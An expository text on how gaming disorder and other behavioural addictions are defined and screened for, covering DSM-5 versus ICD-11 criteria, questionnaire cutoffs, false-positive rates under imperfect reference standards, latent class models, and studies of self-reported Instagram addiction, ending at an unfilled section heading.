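The DSM-5 proposal and ICD-11 differ in which signs they include and how they combine them. The DSM-5 proposal requires at least five of its nine signs, so 256 combinations qualify as the same disorder, and two people with the disorder can share only one sign. ICD-11 requires all three of its criteria (impaired control, priority over other activities and continuation despite harm), and the pattern must normally last at least 12 months.

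Two hypothetical players, Anna and Ben, answer a questionnaire truthfully. Anna thinks about games all day, feels low when she cannot play, wants to play more and more, lies to her flatmates about her hours, and plays to escape bad moods. These five DSM-5 signs make her a case on that questionnaire, although she meets none of the three ICD-11 criteria. Ben has tried to cut down and failed, has dropped his other interests, keeps playing despite the problems it causes, and is about to lose his job over it. He meets all the ICD-11 criteria but has only four of the nine DSM-5 signs. No DSM-5 cutoff can reproduce the ICD-11 classifications of these two players, because any cutoff low enough to include Ben also includes Anna.

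Karhulahti and colleagues conclude from the Finnish results that the questionnaires identify different groups and probably measure different problems. However, they see the two DSM-based questionnaires as differing more in degree than in kind, and the scoring supports this. The GAS-7 counts a sign if the player reports it "sometimes", whereas the IGDT-10 requires "often". Applying a stricter rule to much the same signs would produce a smaller group that falls mostly within the larger one, which is what they found.

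Strictness alone cannot explain the 18 people who met the ICD-11 criteria but not the DSM-5 ones. Some of them may be like Ben. But two imperfect questionnaires will disagree about many people near a cutoff even if both measure the same thing, and when cases are this rare, a few inconsistent answers change the overlap a lot. The 42% overlap is therefore weaker evidence for two separate conditions than it looks.

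Wellbeing is a poor basis for choosing between the definitions, because an unhappy person may play for comfort without having lost control, and a willing addict may be cheerful. The DSM-IV group scored 0.40 standard deviations below the general population on mental health. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the general population would still score below that group's average. In exploratory analyses, the ICD-11 group also had poorer mental health, while the DSM-5 group did not differ significantly from the general population on mental health and reported better physical health. Those two groups are too small to support firm conclusions, though a larger sample would show more reliably which group is unhappier.

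### What the questionnaires ask

*Screening and assessment tools for gaming disorder* (King, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) found 32 English-language tools in 320 studies with a total of 462,249 participants. Researchers had published an average of 2.5 new tools a year since 2013. Most tools covered impaired control and harm to the person's daily life, but they covered the other criteria unevenly, especially continued play despite harm, which ICD-11 requires for a diagnosis.

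In the review, no tool was clearly superior, but five had stronger evidence behind them. The GAS-7 and the IGDT-10 are both among the five, yet in Finland one flagged more than seven times as many people as the other. The evidence covers properties such as whether a tool's items correlate with one another and whether its scores correlate with other measures, and a questionnaire can do well on all of these with almost any cutoff.

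Prevalence estimates vary just as widely across studies. The review cites a German school survey of 11,003 adolescents that found gaming disorder in 1.2%, and a study in seven European countries that found it in 1.6%. It also cites studies with rates above 15% or 20%, which it says "seem to defy logic". Most people would probably agree that fewer than a fifth of teenagers have gaming disorder, but that judgement relies on a prior belief about the base rate. It can rule out only extreme estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.4% to 0.9%.

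A closer look at the wording comes from King, Billieux and colleagues (2020), in *Face validity evaluation of screening tools for gaming disorder*. Face validity is the extent to which an item appears, on reading, to fit the condition it is meant to measure. Three professional raters independently read all 417 items from 29 tools, discussed some of their disagreements, and kept only the objections on which all three agreed. They objected to 71 items in 23 of the tools. Some items were confusing, such as one about never missing meals because of gaming, where a single skipped meal changes the answer. Others counted normal or even beneficial parts of gaming as symptoms:

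| Item | Tool | The raters' objection |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel good and very interested while I play online game" | POGU | Describes a positive experience |
| "Did you play games to forget about real life?" | GAS-7 | Escape from reality is part of entertainment |
| "Do you spend much free time on games?" | GAS-21 | Play in free time is unlikely to interfere with anything |
| "I play Internet games to remove or avoid negative feelings" | IGUESS | Relieving a bad mood may be healthy |

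The IGUESS questionnaire helped select Korean pupils for clinical interviews. The raters also found two confusing questions in the DIA, the interview that the Korean clinicians used, so the problem affects interviews as well as self-report questionnaires.

The raters' method cannot show how many people an item misclassifies, since someone who answers yes to the question about real life still needs three more signs to count as a case on the GAS-7. But a player with four real signs on a nine-sign list needs only one more to reach the cutoff, and an item that most contented players would endorse can easily supply it. The count of 71 is probably conservative because it required agreement, and after a second round two raters still made 47 objections that the third rejected.

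Rewording would fix the confusing questions but not the IGUESS item about playing to escape a bad mood. Such play is one of the nine DSM-5 signs, so a questionnaire that asks about it follows the definition. If that item puts a contented player above the cutoff, the error comes from the definition.

### The dispute over overpathologizing

Critics say a definition overpathologizes when it treats ordinary behaviour as illness. The WHO's plan to include gaming disorder in ICD-11 started a long argument about this. In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (2018), van Rooij and colleagues accept that some people's gaming is connected with serious problems in their lives, but argue that a formal diagnosis needs much stronger evidence than a research topic does, because people can abuse diagnoses. They ask for preregistered studies and for a reason to single out gaming from other absorbing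 activities. They also want clinicians to try treating depression or social anxiety first, in case these cause the gaming. They acknowledge that a diagnosis could have benefits, but think these do not yet outweigh the risks, and urge the WHO to postpone including it.

Van Rooij and colleagues were replying to ten commentaries, most of which had favoured the diagnosis. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Rumpf, Achab and colleagues answered that there was a clinical and public health need for it. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* quotes Vladimir Poznyak saying that inclusion "will facilitate appropriate diagnosis and treatment", and reports that members of the Royal College of Psychiatrists in Britain welcomed the decision. According to *Moral panic and gaming disorder*, supporters also expect inclusion to stimulate research on treatment and prevention.

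*Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* describes supporters of the diagnosis as mostly psychiatrists and clinically oriented psychologists, and opponents as mainly media psychologists. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the two groups working with different people, and both could be right about the people they study. Clinicians see teenagers who have stopped going to school, and may struggle to get them treated without a diagnosis. Media psychologists survey ordinary players, and because very few of these players have a disorder, many of those flagged don't have one.

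The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Several supporters want a high threshold so that keen players do not count as disordered. King and colleagues describe "highly engaged" players who often think about games and look for chances to play, but come to no harm. The ICD-11 requirement that every criterion be present protects such players better than a count of five signs, provided that whoever applies it can tell impaired control from enthusiasm. Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody has shown that clinicians can. Chinese psychiatrists who watched the same interview disagreed, which lends that reply some support.

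Experts have also tried to settle the criteria by consensus. In a Delphi study, panel members rate a set of proposals, see how the others answered, and rate them again until enough members agree. Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues used this method in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021), asking 29 experts from several countries to rate the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria. The panel concluded that needing to play more and playing to escape a bad mood do not distinguish problem gaming from healthy gaming. It rated most of the ICD-11 guidelines highly.

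This agrees with the raters' objections to the questionnaire items, though King worked on both projects, so the two results are not fully independent. It is a good reason to drop the two signs, but the panel established only which criteria experts accept, and experts who had all trained on the same clinical picture could share the same mistake. Dropping the signs would also reclassify people. Unless the committee lowered the cutoff as well, someone with exactly five DSM-5 signs, one of them escape, would have four and stop being a case, and a flag on that person would change from a true positive to a false positive.

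### Whether there is a natural boundary

If people with gaming disorder formed a distinct group, there would be a correct cutoff, and researchers could look for it. Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical methods for testing whether such a group exists. One version needs two measures, such as the strength of a person's failed attempts to stop and the harm that gaming has done. The researcher ranks everyone on the first measure, divides the ranking at some point, and calculates how much higher the upper group's average is than the lower group's on the second measure. Plotting this difference for every possible division gives a curve.

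Suppose 900 ordinary players have an average harm score of 1, and 100 disordered players have an average of 6. The ranking puts all the disordered players at the top, and within each group a person's rank is unrelated to harm. If the ranking is divided exactly between the groups, the average harm scores above and below the division differ by 5. If the division is lower, so that 300 ordinary players join the 100 disordered ones above it, the averages are 2.25 and 1, a difference of 1.25. If it is higher, with only 50 disordered players above it, the averages are 6 and about 1.3, a difference of 4.7. A curve of the difference against the position of the division therefore peaks at the boundary between the groups. If harm rose steadily along the whole ranking, the curve would have no such peak. Real data are messier, so researchers compare their curve with curves from simulated data, some with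 two distinct groups and some with a steady rise in harm.

A clear peak would be evidence for a category. It would support models with two classes of people, and it would mean that some cutoffs are better than others regardless of what a committee decides. But the peak shows only that the population contains a distinct group, which need not be people who have lost control. People who jokingly choose the most extreme answer throughout a questionnaire also form a group, and they score high on both measures. The Finns who reported the worst gaming problems often failed the control question, so a taxometric study based on self-report would have to rule out joke answers as the source of the peak. Using measures from different sources, such as play records and a parent's account, would make that explanation less likely.

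The opposite result is also limited, because a small category can be hard to detect in a survey where only 31 of 8,217 people meet the strictest definition. The Finnish study applied each questionnaire's recommended cutoff and compared the resulting groups, so it did not test for a boundary. It found that most of the DSM-5 group fell within the larger DSM-IV group. A continuum with two cutoffs would produce this overlap, but so could a category surrounded by people with milder problems.

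### Moving the cutoff

Without a natural boundary, a committee has to decide how many signs make a case. Suppose an interviewer counts DSM-5 signs in 1,000 players without error, and a short questionnaire flags 65 of them.

| Signs found by the interviewer | Players | Flagged by the questionnaire | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 850 | 10 | 1% |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
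| 5 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 6 or more | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The questionnaire's error rates depend on how many signs make a case:

| Signs required | Cases | False positives | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 47 | 4.8% | 90% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | 35 | 3.6% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 2.2% | 56% | 69% |
| 3 | 150 | 10 | 1.2% | 37% | 85% |

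When the requirement drops from six signs to five, 12 false positives become true positives, even though the players' behaviour and answers are unchanged and the questionnaire still flags the same 65 people. The eight other players with five signs, whom the questionnaire did not flag, change from true negatives to missed cases. By the time the requirement reaches three signs, the false-positive rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the questionnaire misses most of the people who now count as cases.

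A developer could lower a questionnaire's false-positive rate by choosing a broader definition of the disorder. Sensitivity would fall, but anyone who read only the false-positive rate would think the questionnaire had improved. Comparisons between detectors from different studies have the same problem. If one study required six signs and the other four, the detector with the higher false-positive rate may be the better one.

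There can still be good reasons for choosing one cutoff over another. A school that wants to offer pupils a friendly conversation can tolerate many unnecessary offers, whereas a psychiatrist about to put a diagnosis on a child's record should want far fewer mistakes. These reasons depend on the consequences of acting or failing to act, so the right cutoff for the school may be wrong for the psychiatrist, even for the same child.

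The share of players the questionnaire flags at each number of signs does not depend on the cutoff for gaming disorder. That share is 60% for players with five signs and 1% for those with two or fewer. If a study publishes these shares and the number of players at each level, readers can calculate the false-positive rate for the definition they prefer. They can also check whether the questionnaire ranks people well, since a useful one should flag a larger share of players as the number of signs rises.

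Ranking can also be more reliable than diagnosis, as the Trondheim raters' close agreement on symptom counts suggests. But a ranking still requires agreement on which signs to count. Anna ranks above Ben on the nine DSM-5 signs but below him on the three ICD-11 criteria, and no cutoff can make the two rankings agree.

Researchers can also measure error against a cutoff that they state in full, as the study of Korean pupils did. Another team could repeat the measurement and find that the study's estimate of the questionnaire's false-positive rate, 9.6%, was too high or too low. To learn the questionnaire's rate for ICD-11 gaming disorder, the team would have to interview pupils again using the ICD-11 criteria, because they could not tell from the number of DSM-5 signs a pupil has whether those signs include the three that ICD-11 requires.

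## Estimating error without a gold standard by latent class models

Interviewing pupils again with the ICD-11 criteria would be slow and expensive, and a second interviewer might diagnose different pupils. Some researchers have therefore tested gaming questionnaires without clinicians. They fit a latent class model, which sorts people into unobserved groups by the pattern of their answers, and use one of those groups as the reference standard.

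### Two questionnaires tested against inferred groups

The IGDT-10, the DSM-5 questionnaire in the Finnish survey, is one of them. For *Validation of the Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test (IGDT-10)*, Király, Sleczka and colleagues (2017) recruited 4,887 players through a Hungarian gaming magazine and recorded which of the nine DSM-5 signs each player reported "often". They fitted models with up to five classes and chose the four-class model. Members of the fourth class, 2.6% of the sample, had the highest estimated probability of reporting all nine signs. They treated this class as the disordered players and as the "gold standard", and concluded that the DSM-5 cutoff of five signs best separated it from everyone else. The cutoff flagged 138 players, and the class contained about 127.

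Pontes, Király and colleagues (2014), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of DSM-5 Internet Gaming Disorder*, had used the same approach for the IGD-20, a 20-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 100. They gave it to 1,003 players from online forums and calculated each player's average on six subscales, such as withdrawal, conflict and relapse. A latent profile model, which is a latent class model for numerical scores, divided the players into five classes. The researchers called the 53 players in the highest-scoring class disordered gamers.

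| | In the "disordered" class | In another class |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 71 or more | 51 | 3 |
| Score below 71 | 2 | 947 |

With this class as the reference, a cutoff of 71 has a sensitivity of 96%, a false-positive rate of 0.3% and a positive predictive value of 94%. The Korean questionnaire did far worse on all three measures when researchers checked it against clinicians.

The IGD-20 did so well because the class and the score come from the same 20 answers. A player who agrees strongly with items on all six subscales ends up in the top class and also gets a high total. If all 53 members of that class had filled in the questionnaire as a joke, the table would be identical. The total score is therefore useful for assigning people to the classes quickly, but the table doesn't show whether the people in the top class have lost control.

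The researchers also chose the name of the class. The next class, with 167 members, scored well above average on conflict and relapse, and Pontes and colleagues called it "at risk". If those players also have the disorder, there are 220 cases. A cutoff of 71 flags at most 54 of them, so its sensitivity falls from 96% to about 25%.

The analysis did distinguish two groups that no cutoff on the total score could separate. The at-risk players and a class of 104 "low risk" enthusiasts had nearly the same average score per item (3.01 and 2.93 out of 5), but the at-risk players scored much higher on conflict (3.10 against 2.14). Pontes and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the pattern of a player's answers as well as the total.

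Both teams asked for clinical studies to check their cutoffs, and Király and colleagues acknowledged that their findings rested entirely on statistical testing. *Validation of the Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test (IGDT-10)* (Mihara, Osaki and colleagues, 2022) reports such a check in Japan. Specialists in gaming disorder interviewed 244 players aged 10 to 30 from the general population and diagnosed eight. With its original scoring and a cutoff of five, the IGDT-10 flagged one player, who was not among the eight. When the researchers also counted signs that players reported "sometimes", the questionnaire found seven of the eight but also flagged 35 of the other 236, a false-positive rate of 14.8%.

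Eight cases are too few to estimate sensitivity well. The cutoff missed all of them, but its true sensitivity could still be as high as about 37%, and the interviewers may have been wrong about some of the cases. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cutoff identifies the disordered players. Mihara and colleagues suggest that the Hungarian latent class analysis may not have captured a meaningful target group. They also cite a Taiwanese interview study in which the same cutoff had a sensitivity of only 44%.

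Researchers still use the cutoff, including as a reference standard for other detectors. *Red Box, Green Box* (2025) tests a new self-report measure of how often people engage in a behaviour, and uses an IGDT-10 score of five or more to identify problem gamers. In *Defining an optimal cut-off for subscales without a gold standard*, Demir and Yüksel (2026) propose a general method for setting cutoffs from latent classes. They plot the probability of belonging to a latent class against the questionnaire score and place the cutoff at the curve's inflection point.

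### What an imperfect reference does to the figures

Latent class models are an attempt to solve a real problem, which is that a detector's measured error rates also contain the errors of whatever it is checked against. Let p be the base rate, S_D and F_D the detector's true sensitivity and false-positive rate, and S_R and F_R those of the reference standard. If the two make their errors independently, then

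apparent sensitivity = [p S_D S_R + (1 − p) F_D F_R] / [p S_R + (1 − p) F_R]

apparent false-positive rate = [p S_D (1 − S_R) + (1 − p) F_D (1 − F_R)] / [p (1 − S_R) + (1 − p)(1 − F_R)]

Apparent specificity is one minus the second figure. The denominator of the first formula is the share of people whom the reference flags, and the numerator is the share whom both tests flag, some correctly and some wrongly. The second formula does the same for people whom the reference does not flag. "Independently" here refers to conditional independence, which means that among people of the same true status, an error by one test does not change the probability that the other is wrong about the same person.

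Suppose 2% of 100,000 players are compulsive. The detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the reference has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Flagged by | Compulsive | Not compulsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,440 | 98 | 1,538 |
| Detector only | 360 | 4,802 | 5,162 |
| Reference only | 160 | 1,862 | 2,022 |
| Neither | 40 | 91,238 | 91,278 |

A researcher sees only the last column. The reference flags 3,560 people and the detector flags 1,538 of them, so the detector appears to have a sensitivity of 43%, less than half the true figure. Of the 96,440 people the reference does not flag, the detector flags 5,162, so its apparent false-positive rate is 5.4%, compared with a true rate of 5%.

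The estimated false-positive rate stays accurate because the condition is rare. Nearly everyone the reference leaves unflagged is a non-case, so its 400 missed cases barely matter among 96,440 people. But more than half of the people it flags are not compulsive, and a good detector leaves most of them unflagged, so it appears to miss cases. In a clinic where 30% of patients are compulsive, the estimated false-positive rate would be too high as well, at 11.8% with the same two tests, because the detector would correctly flag many of the cases that the reference missed.

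Now suppose the errors are not independent. The detector and the reference keep their error rates, but both wrongly flag 1.5% of non-cases, perhaps because these people describe an ordinary hobby in dramatic terms. That is 1,470 people, compared with 98 if the errors were independent. The number flagged by both rises to 2,910 and the number flagged by the detector alone falls to 3,790. The detector now appears to have a sensitivity of 82% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

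Each shared error makes the detector look better on both figures, because it is counted as a correctly found case instead of a false positive. A researcher would probably be more satisfied with 82% and 3.9% than with 43% and 5.4%, although the false-positive rate in the second example is further from the truth.

### Corrections, bounds and composite references

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed the methods that medical researchers use in this situation. The simplest ones require the reference's own error rates. Let d be the share of people whom the detector flags, r the share whom the reference flags, and a the share whom both flag. With independent errors, the formulas above can be solved for the true values:

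p = (r − F_R) / (S_R − F_R)

S_D = (a − F_R d) / (r − F_R)

F_D = (S_R d − a) / (S_R − r)

In the first example these give exactly 2%, 90% and 5%. In the second, with shared errors, they give a sensitivity of 178%, which is obviously wrong because it is impossible. A smaller violation can produce a wrong but believable figure. If the two tests share errors on 0.2% of non-cases instead of the 0.1% expected by chance, the corrected sensitivity is 96%.

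Other methods give an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value. In the shared-error example, the reference's error rates imply that 2,000 people are compulsive and that the reference wrongly flagged 1,960 others. The detector flagged 6,700 people, so at least 4,700 of them are false positives. Both tests flagged 2,910 people, and at least 950 of these must be compulsive, because the reference wrongly flagged only 1,960. So at most 5,750 of the detector's flags are wrong, and its false-positive rate is between 4.8% and 5.9%, however the two tests' errors are related. Its sensitivity could be from 48% to 100%.

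Discrepancy analysis uses a third test only on people about whom the first two tests, the detector and the reference, disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that the method is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased. Fewer people need the third test, but when the first two tests agree, both are assumed to be right, so their shared errors are counted as correct results. Even a perfect third test can therefore only lower the detector's error count or leave it unchanged.

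| Method | Independent errors: sensitivity, false-positive rate | Shared errors: sensitivity, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 90%, 5.0% | 90%, 5.0% |
| Direct comparison | 43%, 5.4% | 82%, 3.9% |
| Correction assuming independence | 90%, 5.0% | 178%, 3.2% |
| Bounds | 0–97%, 4.9–6.8% | 48–100%, 4.8–5.9% |
| Discrepancy analysis, perfect third test | 92%, 4.9% | 95%, 3.6% |

When the tests share errors, the correction gives a false-positive rate further from the truth than the direct comparison did. Newer versions of discrepancy analysis also give the third test to a sample of the people on whom the first two agreed. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

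A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. Suppose two references each have the error rates of the one above, and all errors are independent. The detector's apparent sensitivity is 33% if a case is anyone flagged by either reference, and 87% if both must flag the person. Its apparent false-positive rate hardly changes, at 5.1% under the first rule and 5.6% under the second. The stricter rule is much better for estimating sensitivity in this example because wrong flags are the main problem when a condition is rare, and two independent references seldom wrongly flag the same person. This advantage disappears if the two references share their errors.

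The composite must not include the detector under test, because the detector would then be partly compared with itself, an error known as incorporation bias. The gaming questionnaires are an extreme case, since their reference groups were based entirely on answers to the same questionnaires.

### How agreement can reveal accuracy

None of these methods helps if the reference's error rates are unknown. A latent class model can estimate them along with the other unknowns, but only if the data contain enough information. Two tests in one population produce four counts, only three of which are free to vary because they must add up to the number of people. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the base rate and each test's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

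Many different sets of values then fit the same data. The shared-error counts could also have come from a population in which 3.56% are compulsive, the reference is perfect, and the detector has a sensitivity of 82% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. Testing a million more people would not show which explanation is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the data.

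| Design | Free observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations (the Hui-Walter design) | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population, one term for shared errors | 15 | 10 |

The Hui-Walter design gives the same two tests to two populations with different base rates. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, the second population adds three observations but only one unknown, its own base rate. For gaming, an obvious choice would be a clinic and a school, but a questionnaire's specificity can differ between those settings, as the Korean figures for the IGUESS suggest.

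Three tests in one population need no such assumption, because the amount of agreement between each pair provides the missing information. If tests A and B have independent errors, the share of people whom both flag exceeds the share expected by chance by

p (1 − p)(S_A − F_A)(S_B − F_B)

The two accurate tests in the first example therefore agree more often than two poor ones would. Adding a third test, C, gives three pairs. If we multiply the excess for A and B by the excess for A and C, then divide by the excess for B and C, the terms for B and C cancel, leaving p(1 − p)(S_A − F_A)². The share of people whom all three tests flag then lets us find the base rate, p.

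The data do not determine which of the two classes has the condition. Swapping the class labels exchanges each test's sensitivity with its false-positive rate and fits the data equally well, so researchers have to assume that the tests are better than chance. The model also uses all seven observations to estimate its seven unknowns, which leaves none to check it against, so it will usually fit whether or not its assumptions are true.

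The nine yes-or-no signs in the gaming questionnaires give 511 free proportions, far more than the 39 unknowns in a four-class model. But the player was the only source of information.

### Why the assumptions fail for compulsion

The calculation infers accuracy from excess agreement, so it also counts shared errors as accuracy. Detectors of compulsion are likely to share errors because a questionnaire, a clinical interview and a play diary all depend on what the same person says. Someone who hides a failed attempt to stop in one will probably hide it in all three.

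Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 players two questionnaires and an interview. Fifty of the players are compulsive, but only 30 of them admit it. Another 40 are in full control but say they are not. Each instrument flags 90% of the 70 people who report a problem and 2% of the 930 who don't. Among people who give the same account of themselves, whether one instrument flags a person is independent of whether the others do.

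| | Latent class estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 7% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of each instrument | 90% | 55% |
| False-positive rate of each instrument | 2% | 5.7% |

The class identified by the model consists of people who say they have a problem. The model fits the data perfectly because the instruments are independent given a person's own account, so a test of fit would not detect anything wrong. Adding more questionnaires would make the estimates more precise but no more accurate.

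The two columns of the table are two explanations of the same data, one with independent errors and accurate instruments, the other with shared errors and mediocre instruments. Albert and Dodd gave the standard warning about this ambiguity in *A cautionary note on robustness of latent class models* (2004), which Mihara and colleagues cite against the Hungarian cutoff. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about how errors are related have each fitted well but produced different estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

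Records from a game's servers would be a better third test, because they do not depend on what the player admits. But they show hours and spending, and a contented enthusiast may have more of both than someone who keeps trying to quit. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, stress that a latent class model assumes all its tests correspond to the same condition. If two tests measure playing time and the third is a questionnaire about control, the inferred class may simply be heavy players. Researchers who want independent errors therefore have to find sources that rely less on the player's own account, but these may also measure compulsion less directly.

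Latent class models also assume that the population divides into distinct classes. A two-class model will produce two classes even if severity rises steadily across the population, in which case it splits the scale into a lower and an upper part. People within each part still differ in severity, so their answers remain correlated, and adding more classes improves the fit by cutting the scale into smaller pieces.

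The Hungarian data are compatible with this. Király and colleagues found that a single continuous scale of severity fitted the nine signs well, and in the same paper used a four-class model to find the disordered players. Siste, Hanafi and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Indonesian Ten-item Internet Gaming Disorder Test*, found three classes among 1,233 students with the same questionnaire. The difference may come from the populations or the sample sizes, but it makes the top class harder to see as a natural group. A good fit for a class model also does not settle whether gaming disorder is a category at all. *Coping, escapism, and fantasy motives and depression symptoms* (2025), a Swedish study, avoids the problem by treating IGDT-10 scores as a continuous measure of severity.

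### Dependence terms, priors and sensitivity analysis

Statisticians who use latent class models have ways of dealing with these problems, such as including shared errors in the model. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) analysed stool samples from 623 patients who might have had campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. The usual reference is a laboratory culture, which misses some infections because the bacteria die easily. The study also used a DNA test and three tests that detect the bacterium's antigens.

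A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent predicted that all five tests would be positive in 34 samples. They were positive in 41, and the researchers' checks rejected the model. Because the same thing could cause errors in all three antigen tests, the researchers added a hidden quantity for each sample that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on all three. The new model predicted that all five tests would be positive in 40 samples. It narrowly passed the overall checks, although two pairs of tests still showed signs of shared errors. It estimated the sensitivity of culture at 82%, so if a new test had detected the infections that culture missed, they would have been wrongly counted as false positives when the test was judged against culture.

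This is a convincing use of the method. The patients either had the bacterium or did not, the tests worked on different physical principles, and biology suggested which of them would share errors. The five tests also gave 31 free observations for 12 unknowns, which made it possible to reject a bad model. A researcher studying gaming could add a similar term for the tests that rely on the player's word. But if every test does, the term is hard to distinguish from the condition, since both make a person more likely to test positive on all of them. To separate the two, the study would need several tests of loss of control that do not rely on the player's word.

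Another response is to add outside knowledge through a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown. Menten and Lesaffre do this to include what researchers already know about a reference test's accuracy. Such knowledge exists for the campylobacter culture, because contamination is almost the only way a false positive can arise. For a clinical interview about gaming, researchers know roughly how often two psychiatrists agree, but they cannot tell from this how often both are wrong. A prior on the interview's accuracy would therefore be mostly opinion. Where a model is not identifiable, that opinion will still affect the estimates however many players take part.

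A prior can still be useful if researchers state it openly and others can try a different one. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers repeat the calculation under different assumptions and report how much the results change. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, make a similar proposal for medical test studies in general. They recommend that researchers say when the reference is imperfect, consider reporting correlations between tests, and discuss how a biased base rate would affect the results.

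Such an analysis may give researchers a better estimate of the false-positive rate for compulsion than of sensitivity. In the example of the 1,000 players, each instrument flags 8.2% of them. If no more than 5% of players are compulsive, at least 3.2% of all players are false positives, and the false-positive rate is between 3.3% and 8.6% however the errors are related. That range includes the true rate of 5.7% but not the latent class estimate of 2%. But the range depends on the 5% limit, and researchers can defend such a limit only after deciding how little control a player must have to count as compulsive.

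## People who call themselves addicted

Some researchers ask people whether they are addicted instead of using a statistical model. The error rates for the Compulsive Buying Scale come from roughly this method, using shoppers who called themselves compulsive. A self-applied label is easy to collect and comes from the only person who feels the urge, but that person also has to decide what "addicted" means. Studies of Instagram and pornography suggest that this decision depends partly on what people have just read and on whether they approve of what they do.

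### Instagram users who say they are addicted

Anderson and Wood (2021), in *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, argued that what people take for addiction may be a habit, which they can break by changing the cues that trigger it. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), published in Scientific Reports, they compared whether Instagram users considered themselves addicted with the symptoms those users reported. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 380 American adults with an average age of 44 rated how strongly they agreed that they were addicted to Instagram and answered a questionnaire about symptoms.

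Net Influencer's *Most Instagram Users Overestimate Their Addiction to Social Media, Study Finds* identifies the questionnaire as the Bergen Instagram Addiction Scale. It covers six symptoms: thinking about Instagram a lot, feeling an urge to use it, using it to change one's mood, failing to cut down, withdrawal, and conflict with the rest of one's life. Each symptom scores up to 5, and a total of 24 out of 30 counts as a risk of addiction, not a diagnosis.

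In the survey, 18% of participants agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. Only nine people, or 2%, scored 24 or more. With the symptom scale as the reference standard, at least 59 of the roughly 68 people who called themselves addicted were wrong, which gives the label a false-positive rate of at least 16%. If only substantial agreement counts as applying the label, about 19 people applied it. At least ten of them were wrong, and the minimum false-positive rate falls to 2.7%. (These rates follow from the published percentages.)

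Anderson and Wood conclude that users overestimate their addiction, but their main comparison uses a lenient threshold for calling oneself addicted and a strict one for symptoms. The at-risk threshold of 24 requires an average of 4 across the six items. Someone who gives the highest answer on four symptoms, including failure to cut down and conflict, and the lowest on the other two scores 22 and is not classed as at risk. 20% of participants said they thought about Instagram often or very often, so at least a fifth reported one symptom regularly. Someone in this group who "somewhat" agrees that they are addicted may be using the word accurately in its ordinary sense.

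The label also carried some information about control. Net Influencer reports that people who saw themselves as addicted felt less able to control their use, and had tried to control it more often, than people who saw themselves as habitual users. Anderson and Wood attribute most excessive use to habit, but that doesn't establish whether the user can stop, since some addiction theories define compulsion as a habit that continues regardless of its results. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that social media is designed to be hard to control.

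Two Spanish psychologists commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Natalia Martín-María thought its main limitation was the age of the sample, and wanted a replication with people aged 12 to 30, who use such platforms most. Esther Rincón praised the study but said clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school.

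### Addicted to one's friends

Using a symptom scale to judge the label assumes that the scale is better than the label. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption with a satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They replaced references to Facebook or social media in four published social media questionnaires, including the Bergen scale for Facebook, with "spending time with friends". Warren (2020), in *Are you addicted to spending time with your friends?*, gives the example of an item about spending more time on Facebook than initially intended, which became an item about spending more time with friends.

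The team recruited 807 people through 11 British universities and ran the usual checks on the 37 items. Scores were fairly stable over four weeks, with test-retest correlations of 0.72 to 0.86, and they correlated with personality traits and risk-taking in plausible directions. To classify people as addicted, the researchers required a score of at least 3 out of 5 on more than half of the items, a rule that the makers of the Bergen scale had proposed and many later studies had used. Under that rule, 69% of the participants counted as addicted to their friends.

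Much of the absurdity comes from the scoring. A score of 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so someone who chose that answer for every item would count as an addict, even under Satchell and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires at least a 3 on every item. The scoring matters as much for real social media scales. On the six Bergen items, a person can meet the majority rule with a total of 14, ten points below Anderson and Wood's cutoff. *Social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis in which prevalence estimates ranged from 0 to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% and 25% depending on how strict the classification was.

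A defender of the scales could therefore reply that the satire discredits one lax rule but not a cutoff of 24. They could add that changing the object of a question can change its meaning, so a questionnaire about alcohol may still detect alcoholics even if it produces nonsense when rewritten to be about water. Both replies are fair, and the 69% is not evidence that social media addiction does not exist. The satire is stronger evidence against the validation procedure, because a scale for a condition nobody believes in passed the usual checks. The two psychologists who find 2% of Instagram users at risk use a stricter cutoff than Satchell's, but they have no outside standard to show that it is the right one.

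### The effect of the word "addiction"

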